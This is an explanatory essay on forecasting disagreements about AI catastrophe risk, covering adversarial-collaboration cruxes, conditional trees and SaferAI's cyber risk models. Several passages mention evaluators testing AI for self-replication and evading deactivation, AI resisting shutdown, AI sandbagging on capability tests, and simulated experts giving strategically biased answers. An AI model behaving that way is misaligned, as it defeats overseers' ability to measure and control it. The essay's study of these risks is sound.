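Take a concerned participant with the alias Riley, who put the chance of catastrophe at 30%. One question was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would say by 2030 that their own estimates of the risk had halved. Riley gave this a 20% chance. After a yes, Riley's forecast would fall to 15%, so after a no it would have to rise to 33.75%. The question's value to Riley is

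0.2 × 0.0265 + 0.8 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.0064

This number is hard to interpret on its own, so the institute divides it by the highest value any question could have, which is the value of learning whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who gives the catastrophe a 30% chance, that maximum is 0.265, and the question's value is about 2.4% of it.

The maximum is much lower for the sceptics, because someone at 0.1% is already nearly certain. Someone at 25% has about 70 times as much to learn. Percentages of the maximum make the two groups easier to compare. Readers can recalculate these percentages from the participants' forecasts and the analysis code in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository.

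### What would move each side

The table gives median answers for six of the strongest cruxes. "Worth" is the percentage of the maximum value of information.

| Would this happen by 2030? | Concerned: chance | Risk if yes | Worth | Sceptics: chance | Risk if yes | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 2.43% | 3% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2.04% | 2% | 0.20% | 0% |
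| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 2% | 1.51% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| An evaluator finds dangerous autonomous abilities | 25% | 25% | 1.35% | 1% | 1% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 0.43% | 5% | 1% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 0% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.45% |

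The concerned group would learn most from news about alignment, while the sceptics, who think it would be very hard to kill everyone, would learn more from news about lethal technology. Research that answered one side's questions might therefore not change the other side's minds.

Each group would also learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusts. Participants probably assumed that people with good judgement would have a good reason for changing their minds, and did not mean that they would simply follow the crowd. But such a crux does not identify the reason, and it does not persuade the other side. The median sceptic would not change her forecast at all if the alignment researchers became much less worried.

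The answers to questions on several popular subjects would not have changed the mind of the median member of either group. These subjects included American economic growth averaging 4% a year until 2030, laws requiring tests of AI systems before release, and political polarisation over AI. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and AI risk, and some pointed out that 4% growth would not be very unusual historically.

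A longer-range question, whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, was worth far more to the concerned group, at 8.9% of the maximum. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, with no overlap between the two groups. But if such growth occurred, ten participants would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their forecasts. Some thought that growth on this scale would require extremely powerful AI, which is dangerous, while others thought it would show that people had learned to control such AI. Economists and AI researchers who argue about whether explosive growth will happen may therefore also disagree about whether it would make catastrophe more or less likely.

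Some individuals had stronger cruxes than the medians show. Rosenberg and colleagues took each participant's own best question and found a median worth of 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. For a concerned participant at 25%, a question worth about 5% would have a 20% chance of a yes, which would lower the forecast to about 6%, and an 80% chance of a no, which would raise it to about 30%.

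### When the answer narrows the gap

A question can be informative without bringing two people closer, so the institute used another measure, the value of discrimination, for the expected narrowing of a disagreement. If two forecasters give probabilities p and q, their disagreement is the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between them, which simplifies to

D = (p − q) × log₁₀(odds of p / odds of q)

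value of discrimination = D now − expected D after the answer

To calculate the expectation, the analyst needs one probability for the crux, which the institute gets by taking the geometric mean of the two forecasters' odds. The question is a convergent crux if the expectation is positive and a divergent crux if it is negative.

The question about an evaluator's findings was the strongest convergent crux. The table shows the forecasts of Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant. They were the median pair when Rosenberg and colleagues ranked all pairs by the percentage of disagreement this question would remove.

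| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake gave a yes a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which pool to 22.2%. The expected disagreement is

0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401 ≈ 0.466

This is 5.35% less than the present value. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the 22.7-point gap and conclude that the gap shrinks by about 1.2 percentage points. Averaging the gaps in the table directly, however, gives 21.7 points, a reduction of about 1 point.

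Even this small narrowing depends on using the pooled probability. With Yael's probability of 31.5%, the expected gap after the answer is still 22.7 points, and with Blake's 15% it falls to 20.9. A consistent forecaster can expect the other's forecast to move in a particular direction but not her own, because if she expected her own to move, she would have a reason to move it now.

Because of how the divergence is calculated, two people who give a crux the same probability cannot expect its answer to reduce their measured disagreement, however much it would change their views. A convergent crux must therefore be a question on which their short-range forecasts already differ. Such questions may be scarce, since the most and least worried forecasters in the 2022 tournament largely agreed about short-run developments.

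However, a difference in short-range forecasts is not enough, because resolving it can widen the disagreement about risk. Riley gave the alignment researchers a 20% chance of becoming much less worried, and a sceptic with the alias Claire gave them 1%. The pooled chance is under 5%, so the researchers will probably not become much less worried. Riley's risk forecast would then rise from 30% to nearly 34%. Claire's would stay at 0.0000001% either way. The question would increase their disagreement by about 10%, and it was also the most divergent question for the median pair.

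### A limit on what any crux can do

Sceptics cannot consistently expect a likely event to make them much more worried. A catastrophe can happen with or without a yes to the crux question, so

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

The last term cannot be negative, so P(U) is at least P(C) × P(U | C). Dividing by P(C) gives the limit:

P(U | C) ≤ P(U) / P(C)

Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% and thinks a crux has a 10% chance of resolving yes. If it does, her forecast can rise to at most 0.12% / 10% = 1.2%, and it reaches that only if she thinks a catastrophe is impossible after a no. A yes can raise her forecast to 20% only if she gives it a probability of at most 0.12% / 20% = 0.6%. If she says she would reach 20% after an event she considers 10% likely, her present forecast should be at least 2%.

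The limit is much looser for someone who starts at 20% and moves down. She can consistently give an 80% chance to an answer that would lower her forecast to 0.12%, provided the other answer would make her almost certain of catastrophe. If a likely event brings the two groups together, most of the movement should therefore come from the concerned side. Failing to find a likely event that would alarm the sceptics does not prove that they are stubborn.

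The limit applies to how much a forecaster can expect to change her mind, and a surprising event can still change it completely. But the limit does not fully explain the sceptics' small updates. One question was whether AI systems would kill people in two separate events by 2030, with large and increasing numbers of deaths. The median sceptic gave this a 0.25% chance. If it happened, someone who had given that estimate and put the overall risk at 0.12% could logically raise her risk estimate to as much as 48%. The median sceptic would raise it only to 1.3%. Most of the remaining disagreement with the concerned group would then be about what such events mean.

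### The evaluator question

The leading crux is whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a group with similar aims will conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can devise effective strategies for replicating on their own, acquire resources effectively, and avoid deactivation outside controlled conditions. Participants answered a ten-minute version and a one-hour version. One of these was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, while the next-best question was best for only seven.

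For some pairs of forecasters, learning the answer is expected to reduce disagreement substantially. For example, Riley put the chance of a yes at 55%, while Flint, a sceptic, put it at 1%, and the answer would remove 23% of their disagreement in expectation.

The median concerned participant would lower their forecast from 25% to about 22.8% if the answer were no, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities. The median sceptic would raise theirs from 0.1% to 1% if the answer were yes. The concerned participants disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was closer than they had expected, while others thought it would show that testing works and would push governments to act.

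The question could resolve yes at any time before the end of 2030, when it otherwise resolves no. A yes requires an evaluator to conclude that leading models have all three abilities, so an alarming incident or a finding about one ability is not enough by itself. Forecasters may reasonably change their views on such partial evidence long before the deadline. The project asked only about the full yes, so its numbers do not show how much they should change them.

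The question's wording leaves both a yes and a no open to dispute. A sceptic called James said that models might barely meet the conditions, that having the abilities does not mean using them to harm anyone, and that a yes would lead people to strengthen their safeguards. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results thought one of the detailed criteria was much harder than the others. The reader wrote that, for a leading model designed for specialised hardware, meeting it would take the equivalent of a team of human engineers. If that is right, a no in 2030 might reflect that criterion alone, and should reassure the concerned group less than its forecasts suggest.

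### How reliable are the stated updates?

Value of information depends on people knowing how they would react to events that have not happened, and the evidence that they can predict this is not encouraging. The question about two deadly events also had ten-minute and one-hour versions. In the short version, concerned participants' median forecast would rise to 37% if the answer was yes. In the long version, it would fall to 17%, below the starting forecast of 25%, with individual answers ranging from 6% to 90%. Thinking for an hour reversed the direction of the median update, but participants had considered most of the cruxes for only ten minutes.

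The concerned participants also misjudged how political developments would affect their forecasts. They often expected new AI policies to make little difference, but three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers had begun to take notice.

People may also imagine different events when they read the same question. Asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried forecaster may think of a system that resists a powerful government, while a sceptic may think of a laboratory trick that only technically counts. If both saw the same event, they might make the same update. A new regulation may make forecasters more worried even if they consider it useful, because they think governments would pass it only if AI had become alarming. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants answered this way, so readers can't tell from the numbers which policies would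 reduce the risk.

With only 11 people on each side, the ranking of many cruxes is uncertain. The institute also did not ask about combinations of questions. If the answers to five questions would each remove 5% of a disagreement, together they might remove much less than 25%, because an AI that passes one alarming test probably passes others. They might also remove more than 25%, if people can easily dismiss one alarming event but not three.

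### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer on longer-range questions. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The institute also asked about very bad outcomes from AI, including human extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

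| Period in which a very bad outcome first occurs | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group puts nearly all of the danger in this century, while the sceptics put most of it later. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40%, but their last answer implies only 30%. The two figures can differ because medians need not add up.

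The groups' timelines differed even more when the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics saying it would never happen. The sceptics thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

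These answers suggest that the two groups disagree more about when AI will become dangerous than about whether it ever will. The evidence for this is weak. Most evidence that people can forecast well comes from questions that resolve within two years, and a probability spread over a thousand years may mostly reflect uncertainty about everything. Some of the gap also remains for outcomes less extreme than extinction, even with the same 2100 deadline. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before then, and the median sceptic gave 1%.

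The groups also reason differently about events without precedent. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants trusted such arguments more, and often started from the extinctions of large animals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither group could directly determine which starting point is better from the answer to a question about AI in 2030.

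By contrast, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agree mainly about the near term, according to a joint statement by the two sides in Asterisk. Gradual adoption over the next few years would fit both views, so observing it would settle little between them. The observations most likely to distinguish the two views are whether strong AGI arrives and how fast things change afterward.

### Conditional trees

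The participants in the 2023 project found cruxes by arguing with each other. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tests a method that relies on interviews instead. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network whose branches are the possible answers to forecasting questions, arranged by date.

The institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interview began with the person's probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 by 2100. The interviewer then asked for an event that would greatly change this estimate and was at least 10% likely. The next event could depend on the previous one, so it only had to be 10% likely if the previous one had happened.

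Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert puts the risk at 5%. She sees a 20% chance of a serious AI accident by 2030. Her estimate would rise to 15% if the accident happened and fall to 2.5% if it did not. The interviewer then asks her to imagine that the accident has happened, and she gives a 50% chance that researchers will have a reliable method of controlling advanced AI by 2050. Her estimate would be 5% if they did and 25% if they did not. The tree now has two questions, and the second matters mainly on the branch where the accident has occurred. At each fork, the average of the branch estimates, weighted by their probabilities, equals the estimate before the fork.

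After the interviews, the researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise resolution criteria. A vague worry that AI systems might take power away from citizens became a question about specific harms by 2030. It resolves as yes if, for example, AI systems in some country prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and how their forecasts of extinction would change. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The table lists the five questions in each group with the highest average percentage of the maximum value of information.

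| From the interviews | Worth | From the platforms | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Success in aligning superintelligent AI | 0.28% |
| AI systems take away citizens' rights or assets | 3.55% | A machine passes a demanding version of the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Emulation of a brain | 0.23% |
| Developers try to disable an AI that has sought power | 1.59% | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
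| Pathogens capable of causing extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among those that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the interview questions were 11 times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant.

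The ninefold figure rests on the judgements of eight people who were all relatively sceptical of AI risk. One person can strongly influence an average of eight. If seven raters thought a question worthless and the eighth thought it worth half the maximum, the average would be 6.25%, close to the highest score in the table. The main comparison also uses only those of the 23 questions that resolve by 2030. A different panel might easily find a threefold or a twentyfold gain.

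The platforms' questions were also easy to beat. McCaslin and colleagues chose them by how many people had answered them, and people often write and answer popular questions because they care about the events, not because the answers would reveal something about extinction. The interviewers had asked specifically for events that would change the estimates. The result is reasonable evidence that asking for informative questions helps. It is weaker evidence that the tree helps, since the researchers did not compare it with interviews that simply asked for a list of cruxes.

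The method also revealed subjects that the platforms had neglected. Concrete harms from AI made up 20% of the interview topics but only 7% of the platform topics, while alignment made up 20% and 12%, respectively. The superforecasters found questions about harms especially informative, while the experts also valued questions about alignment. This resembles the division in the adversarial collaboration, though both samples were small.

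Conducting 24 interviews and writing 75 precise questions takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and using language models or paid volunteers to propose and filter questions.

### Exchanging whole models

In the adversarial collaboration, participants gave probabilities for one crux at a time. This works well if they think the same variables matter, but a person's list of variables may leave out the one the disagreement depends on. Forecasters could instead exchange whole models and fill in each other's diagrams as well as their own.

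Suppose a concerned forecaster who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 20% builds a small model around one question, whether researchers will solve alignment. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% fills it in and gives a similar answer about alignment, but a tiny risk of catastrophe even if researchers fail. The concerned forecaster has learned that their views on whether alignment will be solved don't explain the gap between their forecasts, but she still doesn't know what does.

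The sceptic's model is about whether AI will ever have the physical means to kill everyone by 2100. He thinks this is 20% likely and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.6% if AI has the means. She gives 80% and 25%. Both think there is no risk without the means, so the whole gap splits into two factors:

(80 / 20) × (25 / 0.6) = 4 × 41.7 ≈ 167

Their disagreement about physical means accounts for a factor of 4, but most of the gap comes from whether an AI with such means would use them, which neither had modeled. They can now add AI systems' goals as a variable and look for evidence about those goals.

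Rosenberg and colleagues were exploring a simpler exchange, which calculates each side's expected update using the other side's probability for the crux. It would show how far the concerned group would move if the sceptics were right about 2030, and vice versa. Each side would still use its own judgement of what the answer means, so challenging that judgement would require a full exchange of models.

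## The assumptions that link scenarios to evidence

Two forecasters can assign the same probabilities to the same scenarios and still draw different conclusions from the same news. To use a new test result as evidence, a forecaster must judge how likely that result would be if each scenario were true. These judgements are linking assumptions, and forecasters often make them without writing them down.

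Suppose Ana and Ben both give a fast takeoff a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. An AI company then reports that its newest system completed a month-long research project on its own.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this result if a fast takeoff is coming | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of this result if it is not | 15% | 50% |
| Ratio | 4 | 1.2 |
| New odds of a fast takeoff | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3 |
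| New probability | 50% | 23% |

Ana and Ben agree about what to expect before a fast takeoff. Ben changes his forecast less because he thinks such systems would probably appear even without a fast takeoff, and that a shortage of chips would then hold research back. More results of the same kind would bring their forecasts together only slowly. Ana's probability of a fast takeoff would pass 95% after four independent results, and Ben's after 24.

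When there are more than two scenarios, forecasters who agree on how likely a result is under each scenario, and who give a fast takeoff the same starting probability, can still disagree about a fast takeoff after seeing the result. Suppose they agree that the result is 60% likely if a fast takeoff is coming, 30% likely if a slow one is coming and 2% likely if AI will plateau. A forecaster who starts with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% for these scenarios raises her probability of a fast takeoff to 43% after seeing the result. Another who starts with 20%, 20% and 60% raises hers to 63%, because the result nearly rules out the plateau she expected and much of that probability moves to a fast takeoff.

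### SaferAI's method, link by link

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published a method for turning a scenario into a risk estimate. Murray and colleagues developed it for cyberattacks, where there are at least some records of past attacks. They split the risk in each scenario into four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

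In an invented example, if 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success, they cause $10 million of damage a year. If AI raises the figures to 120 groups, 15 attempts, 3% and $600,000, the total rises to $32.4 million. The total more than triples even though no factor rises by more than half.

The method has six steps, and people supply a link in every one.

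| Step | What happens | Where judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scenario | Analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack, then keep a few combinations | They and outside experts decide which combinations are realistic and which AI could affect |
| 2. Pathway and parameters | Analysts divide the attack into steps | They decide which steps an attacker cannot do without |
| 3. Baseline | Analysts estimate each parameter for a world without useful AI | They fill gaps in the records, and an expert reviews the result |
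| 4. Capability indicators | Analysts match each parameter to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks | They decide which benchmark is relevant |
| 5. Effect of AI | Experts estimate each parameter at about five levels of AI performance | The experts supply every number |
| 6. Simulation and total | A computer draws values from the estimates many times and combines them | Analysts choose the shape of each distribution and which parameters are independent |

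The fifth step links test results to harm. The analysts rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, they ask experts to suppose that it is the hardest task an AI can reliably solve, and to estimate the chance that criminals with full access to that AI would succeed at, say, writing a piece of malware. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which describes SaferAI's earlier pilot study, gives an example in which an expert learns that an AI can solve a task named "Unbreakable" and raises their estimate of the chance of success at one step by 5%. The size of that increase is the expert's judgment, because the test result doesn't determine whether it should be 1%, 5% or 20%.

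In the last step, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage. It then repeats the process, picking an expert at random each time. Because each run uses a single expert's ranges, an expert who is pessimistic about every parameter produces runs that are pessimistic throughout, and the final spread of damage estimates includes the disagreement between experts.

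The computer also needs a rule for attacks that can succeed in more than one way. If two independent routes have a 10% and a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. Analysts who suspect they have missed a route can add a "leak", a chance of success by some unlisted means. A leak of 5% would raise the result to about 32%. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge they may have missed some routes. They also leave out any link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier crimes should attract more criminals.

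They tested their review of the baseline figures by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, and sending the model to one of their expert reviewers, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and planted errors may be easier to spot than honest mistakes.

### Nine experts on ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one, ransomware attacks in which criminals steal and encrypt small firms' data. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware model had ten parameters and five levels of AI performance, so a full set of answers was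 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and reasons. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, so they answered twice.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But three of the four factors are quantities, so disagreements about them multiply. If one expert's estimate of each quantity is three times another's, and they agree on the chance of success, their totals differ by a factor of 27.

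The simulated totals were also very skewed. The average increase in risk was higher than the increase in at least three-quarters of the runs, so a minority of extreme estimates largely determined it. A reader who wants to contest the average should start with those estimates.

Some answers suggest that the task was too hard or too long. One expert gave a value for the world with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently having ignored the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI performance. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the others' disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. An expert with a low correlation may be overconfident, or may have good reason to think that the others are wrong.

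The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, but hopes that publishing them will let experts find the estimates they disagree on. This is a realistic aim for ransomware. SaferAI also wants to cover loss of control over AI, but Murray and colleagues note that this risk has no baseline without AI. A model of takeoff would have the same problem, so forecasters would have to use judgement for nearly all the numbers as well as the links between them.

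### Networks for setting risk thresholds

A risk threshold is the level at which a risk becomes intolerable and someone has to act. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the cyber thresholds that AI companies have published. Most describe a capability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help. The company Magic includes a figure in its threshold, a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding such flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. This figure also measures what an attacker could do, so someone still has to judge how much harm would follow.

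Jackson and colleagues propose calculating the probability of harm with a Bayesian network, and use phishing as their case study. SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network, but its diagrams follow the steps of one attack, while Jackson and colleagues' network covers the wider system, including defences. Suppose two analysts agree that phishing losses have a 40% chance of passing a stated limit if email filters stay as they are, and a 10% chance if the filters improve. One thinks improvement is 70% likely and gets 19%. The other thinks it is 30% likely and gets 31%. If a regulator intervenes at 25%, the analysts disagree about whether it should act because they disagree about how likely the filters are to improve. SaferAI's nine models have no variable for defenders' response to AI, so the analysts could not have expressed this dispute directly in them.

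*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, compares the two approaches. Developers of both methods helped write it, so the comparison is informed but not independent.

| | SaferAI's scenarios | Threshold network |
|---|---|---|
| What it represents | The steps of one kind of attack | Causes across the whole system, including defences |
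| Main result | Expected damage, with a range | The probability that risk has crossed a limit |
| What it assumes | A few scenarios can stand for the rest, and defenders do not adapt | The chosen variables and arrows capture the main causes, without loops |
| Where it fits | Finding the steps at which protection would help most | Deciding when to pause a release or require an audit |

The ban on loops is a serious limitation when modelling the feedback that drives takeoff. A modeller can work around it by giving each year its own variables, so that AI in 2027 affects research in 2027, which affects AI in 2028. But each added year means more probabilities to estimate.

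These choices also matter for regulation. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models who sign the European Union's Code of Practice commit to estimating and modelling systemic risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Measure 3.3 calls for "state of the art" risk modelling. According to the workshop paper, the Code does not define that phrase and specialists have not agreed on what it should mean. Two companies could therefore follow the Code and report very different risks from the same test results, because the requirement does not specify the assumptions used to turn test results into risk estimates.

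### What the workshop left open

The participants did not agree on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. If two groups model the same scenario with different structures, comparing their results is itself a research problem.

A larger model also has many more relationships between parameters that modellers can get wrong. Five parameters form ten pairs, and ten form 45. Modellers usually treat the parameters as independent, though an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose AI gives each of an attack's five steps a 50% chance of success. The attack succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if a single underlying ability decides all five. SaferAI partly addresses this by asking experts for the chance of each step given success at the one before. That works only if experts actually imagine the earlier success, which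 is also a difficulty with Carlsmith's premises.

Many participants expected the field to need several models. If models with different assumptions give similar results, confidence should rise, and if the results differ, the modellers can look for the assumption responsible. Models that give different estimates of the risk may still support the same decision. One might put yearly damage at $1 billion and another at $20 billion, yet the same safeguard might rank first in both. Setting a threshold is harder because it depends on the size of the risk. Since any set of scenarios leaves some out, participants thought many current methods give lower bounds on risk, which can help compare safeguards but cannot show that a system is safe enough.

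Jackson and colleagues suggest borrowing a technique from weather forecasting that averages several models and gives more weight to those with better predictive skill. Weather forecasters can measure that skill every day, but for AI catastrophes someone would have to choose the weights, which adds another linking assumption.

Validation is even harder, because fully testing the model would mean waiting for a catastrophe. As a partial solution, the workshop proposed testing the model's components. For example, an uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI. If novice hackers succeed at one step twice as often with AI, a model that assumed a tenfold increase for similar attackers needs revision. The study would not test the model's estimate of how many people want to attack.

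Participants found it more practical to keep track of assumptions. A register would list the evidence for each parameter and how confident the modellers are in it. New information, such as a much more capable AI, a new kind of attack or a surprising test result, could then trigger a review of the entries it affects. Participants preferred this to relying on fixed dates alone, since an annual review could miss a year's worth of rapid change.

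### Language models as simulated experts

SaferAI's method needs thousands of estimates, and few people know enough about both AI and cyberattacks to give them. A language model prompted to answer as an expert is a cheaper source.

In their study of Germany's energy transition, Ross and Ross had a single Google model play five experts, specializing in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. They instructed the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, but required one agreed answer to every question. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, so a critic can look up the stated reason for any score, which is more than most human panels provide. The scores are still not independent, because the five experts share the same training data. The final numbers also show no dissent, because the panel had to reach consensus.

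The panel also supplied the confidence ratings that determine how much the robustness test varies each score. On the scale from −3 to +3, the standard deviation is 0.2 for scores with the highest confidence rating and 1.5 for those with the lowest. If the language model is overconfident, the test will vary its scores too little, and its scenarios will look more robust than they are.

SaferAI used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. In the ransomware model, where Murray and colleagues could compare them with humans, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. The model multiplies three quantities together, so if the simulated experts put each at half the human figure, the total would be an eighth as large. In the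 full model, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

The simulated experts also disagreed less than the humans did, and their ranges did not consistently widen for AI systems more capable than any yet built. They sometimes estimated a smaller effect for a more capable AI, even though the prompt said it could do everything the weaker one could. Using them to study a disagreement would therefore make it look smaller and tidier than it is.

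One odd result shows how a technical choice can pass for a finding. With the AI of October 2025, the expected damage from state espionage and from ransomware against large firms appeared to fall below the baseline. The simulated experts did argue that unreliable tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average by itself. SaferAI calculates the average of a quantity from its lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b:

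average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the most likely damage is $1 million and the range is $0.2 million to $10 million, the average is about $2.4 million. If the most likely damage stays the same but the range is only $0.5 million to $1.5 million, the average falls to $1 million.

Some workshop participants objected that using simulated experts is new and unproven, but interest in testing the approach was also strong, because human experts are scarce and expensive. Jackson and colleagues also worry that the approach is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose dangers they are supposed to measure. A more capable model might give biased answers strategically. Policymakers may also distrust the estimates, even if they are accurate.

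Agreement with humans is a weak test of simulated experts when the humans disagree. In one of SaferAI's checks, reported by Murray and colleagues, experts simulated by a language model closely matched one of two groups of human experts. If one group were worried about AI and the other were not, such a match would show only which group the model resembles.

### Making the links easier to challenge

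Publishing the assumptions is the easiest remedy. For example, SaferAI states its zero leak in a footnote, so any reader can object to it. But modellers can list only the assumptions they have noticed. They may also have good reasons to keep some details private, since a precise account of how to attack a power station would help attackers. Workshop participants favoured sharing general findings widely and detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies, which would leave outside critics unable to check some of the numbers.

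Sensitivity analysis shows which of the listed assumptions matter most. The analyst changes one input, or several together, and records how much the result changes. In the invented ransomware example, suppose experts disagree about whether the chance of success is 1% or 4%, and about whether there are 90 groups or 110. With the other baseline figures unchanged, the estimated yearly damage ranges from $5 million to $20 million depending on the chance of success, but only from $9 million to $11 million depending on the number of groups, so the experts should spend their time on the chance of success.

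Sensitivity analysis cannot reveal a missing variable. Let x stand for all the inputs in the model and z for something that affects the damage but that the modellers left out. The real relationship is F(x, z), but the model is F(x, z₀), where z₀ is the value of z that the modellers assumed without noticing. However many values of x an analyst tries, z stays at z₀. A stable result therefore shows only that the conclusion holds when the inputs the modellers thought of change.

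Murray and colleagues' estimates assume that tests measure an AI's abilities accurately. If testers fail to bring out its full abilities, or if the AI deliberately does badly (sandbagging), the estimates will be too low in every scenario at once. Varying other parameters, such as the number of ransomware groups, would not reveal this error. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure would matter more than any other parameter if they added it to their models.

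Widening the ranges of the existing inputs only partly helps, because the analyst has to guess how much wider to make them and a missing variable may move several inputs together. A missing route to disaster is a worse problem. If every listed route has a zero chance of leading to disaster and the leak (the probability assigned to unlisted routes) is also zero, the calculated risk is zero, however dangerous the missing route is.

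A second model from an independent team has a better chance of exposing a missing variable, because the new team has to choose its own variables. If the two models give different results, the modellers can compare their variables as well as their numbers. This works less well if both teams have read the same essays, consulted the same experts and used the same benchmarks, since they may then leave out the same thing. Thomas Kwa's takeoff model and the AI Futures Project's, for instance, have different structures but both assume that current methods will keep scaling.

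Forecasters can also agree on indicators in advance and write down how likely each one is under each scenario. If Ana and Ben had recorded their 15% and 50% before the company's announcement, neither could have changed the figure afterwards to protect a conclusion they preferred. The record would not show whose linking assumptions were right, because a single result that Ana thought unlikely without a fast takeoff could still have happened without one. People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions, as the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration suggested.

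SaferAI hopes to register predictions before uplift studies take place. One of its ransomware models implies that the number of attacks per group will rise substantially once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security firms to see. But they warn that AI abilities and attack patterns are changing at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute a rise to any particular level of AI ability. Forecasters would therefore also need to agree, before the figures arrive, on how many attacks they would have expected without the improvement in AI.

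## How little shared data there is to settle disputes

Forecasters who register their predictions still need enough results to tell skill from luck. Suppose one forecaster gives 60% to every question on a list, another gives 40%, and the first is right, so about 60% of the answers turn out to be yes. By Bayes' rule, each yes multiplies the odds in her favour by 60/40 = 1.5, and each no divides them by 1.5. An average question therefore adds this much to the natural logarithm of the odds:

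0.6 × ln 1.5 − 0.4 × ln 1.5 = 0.2 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.081

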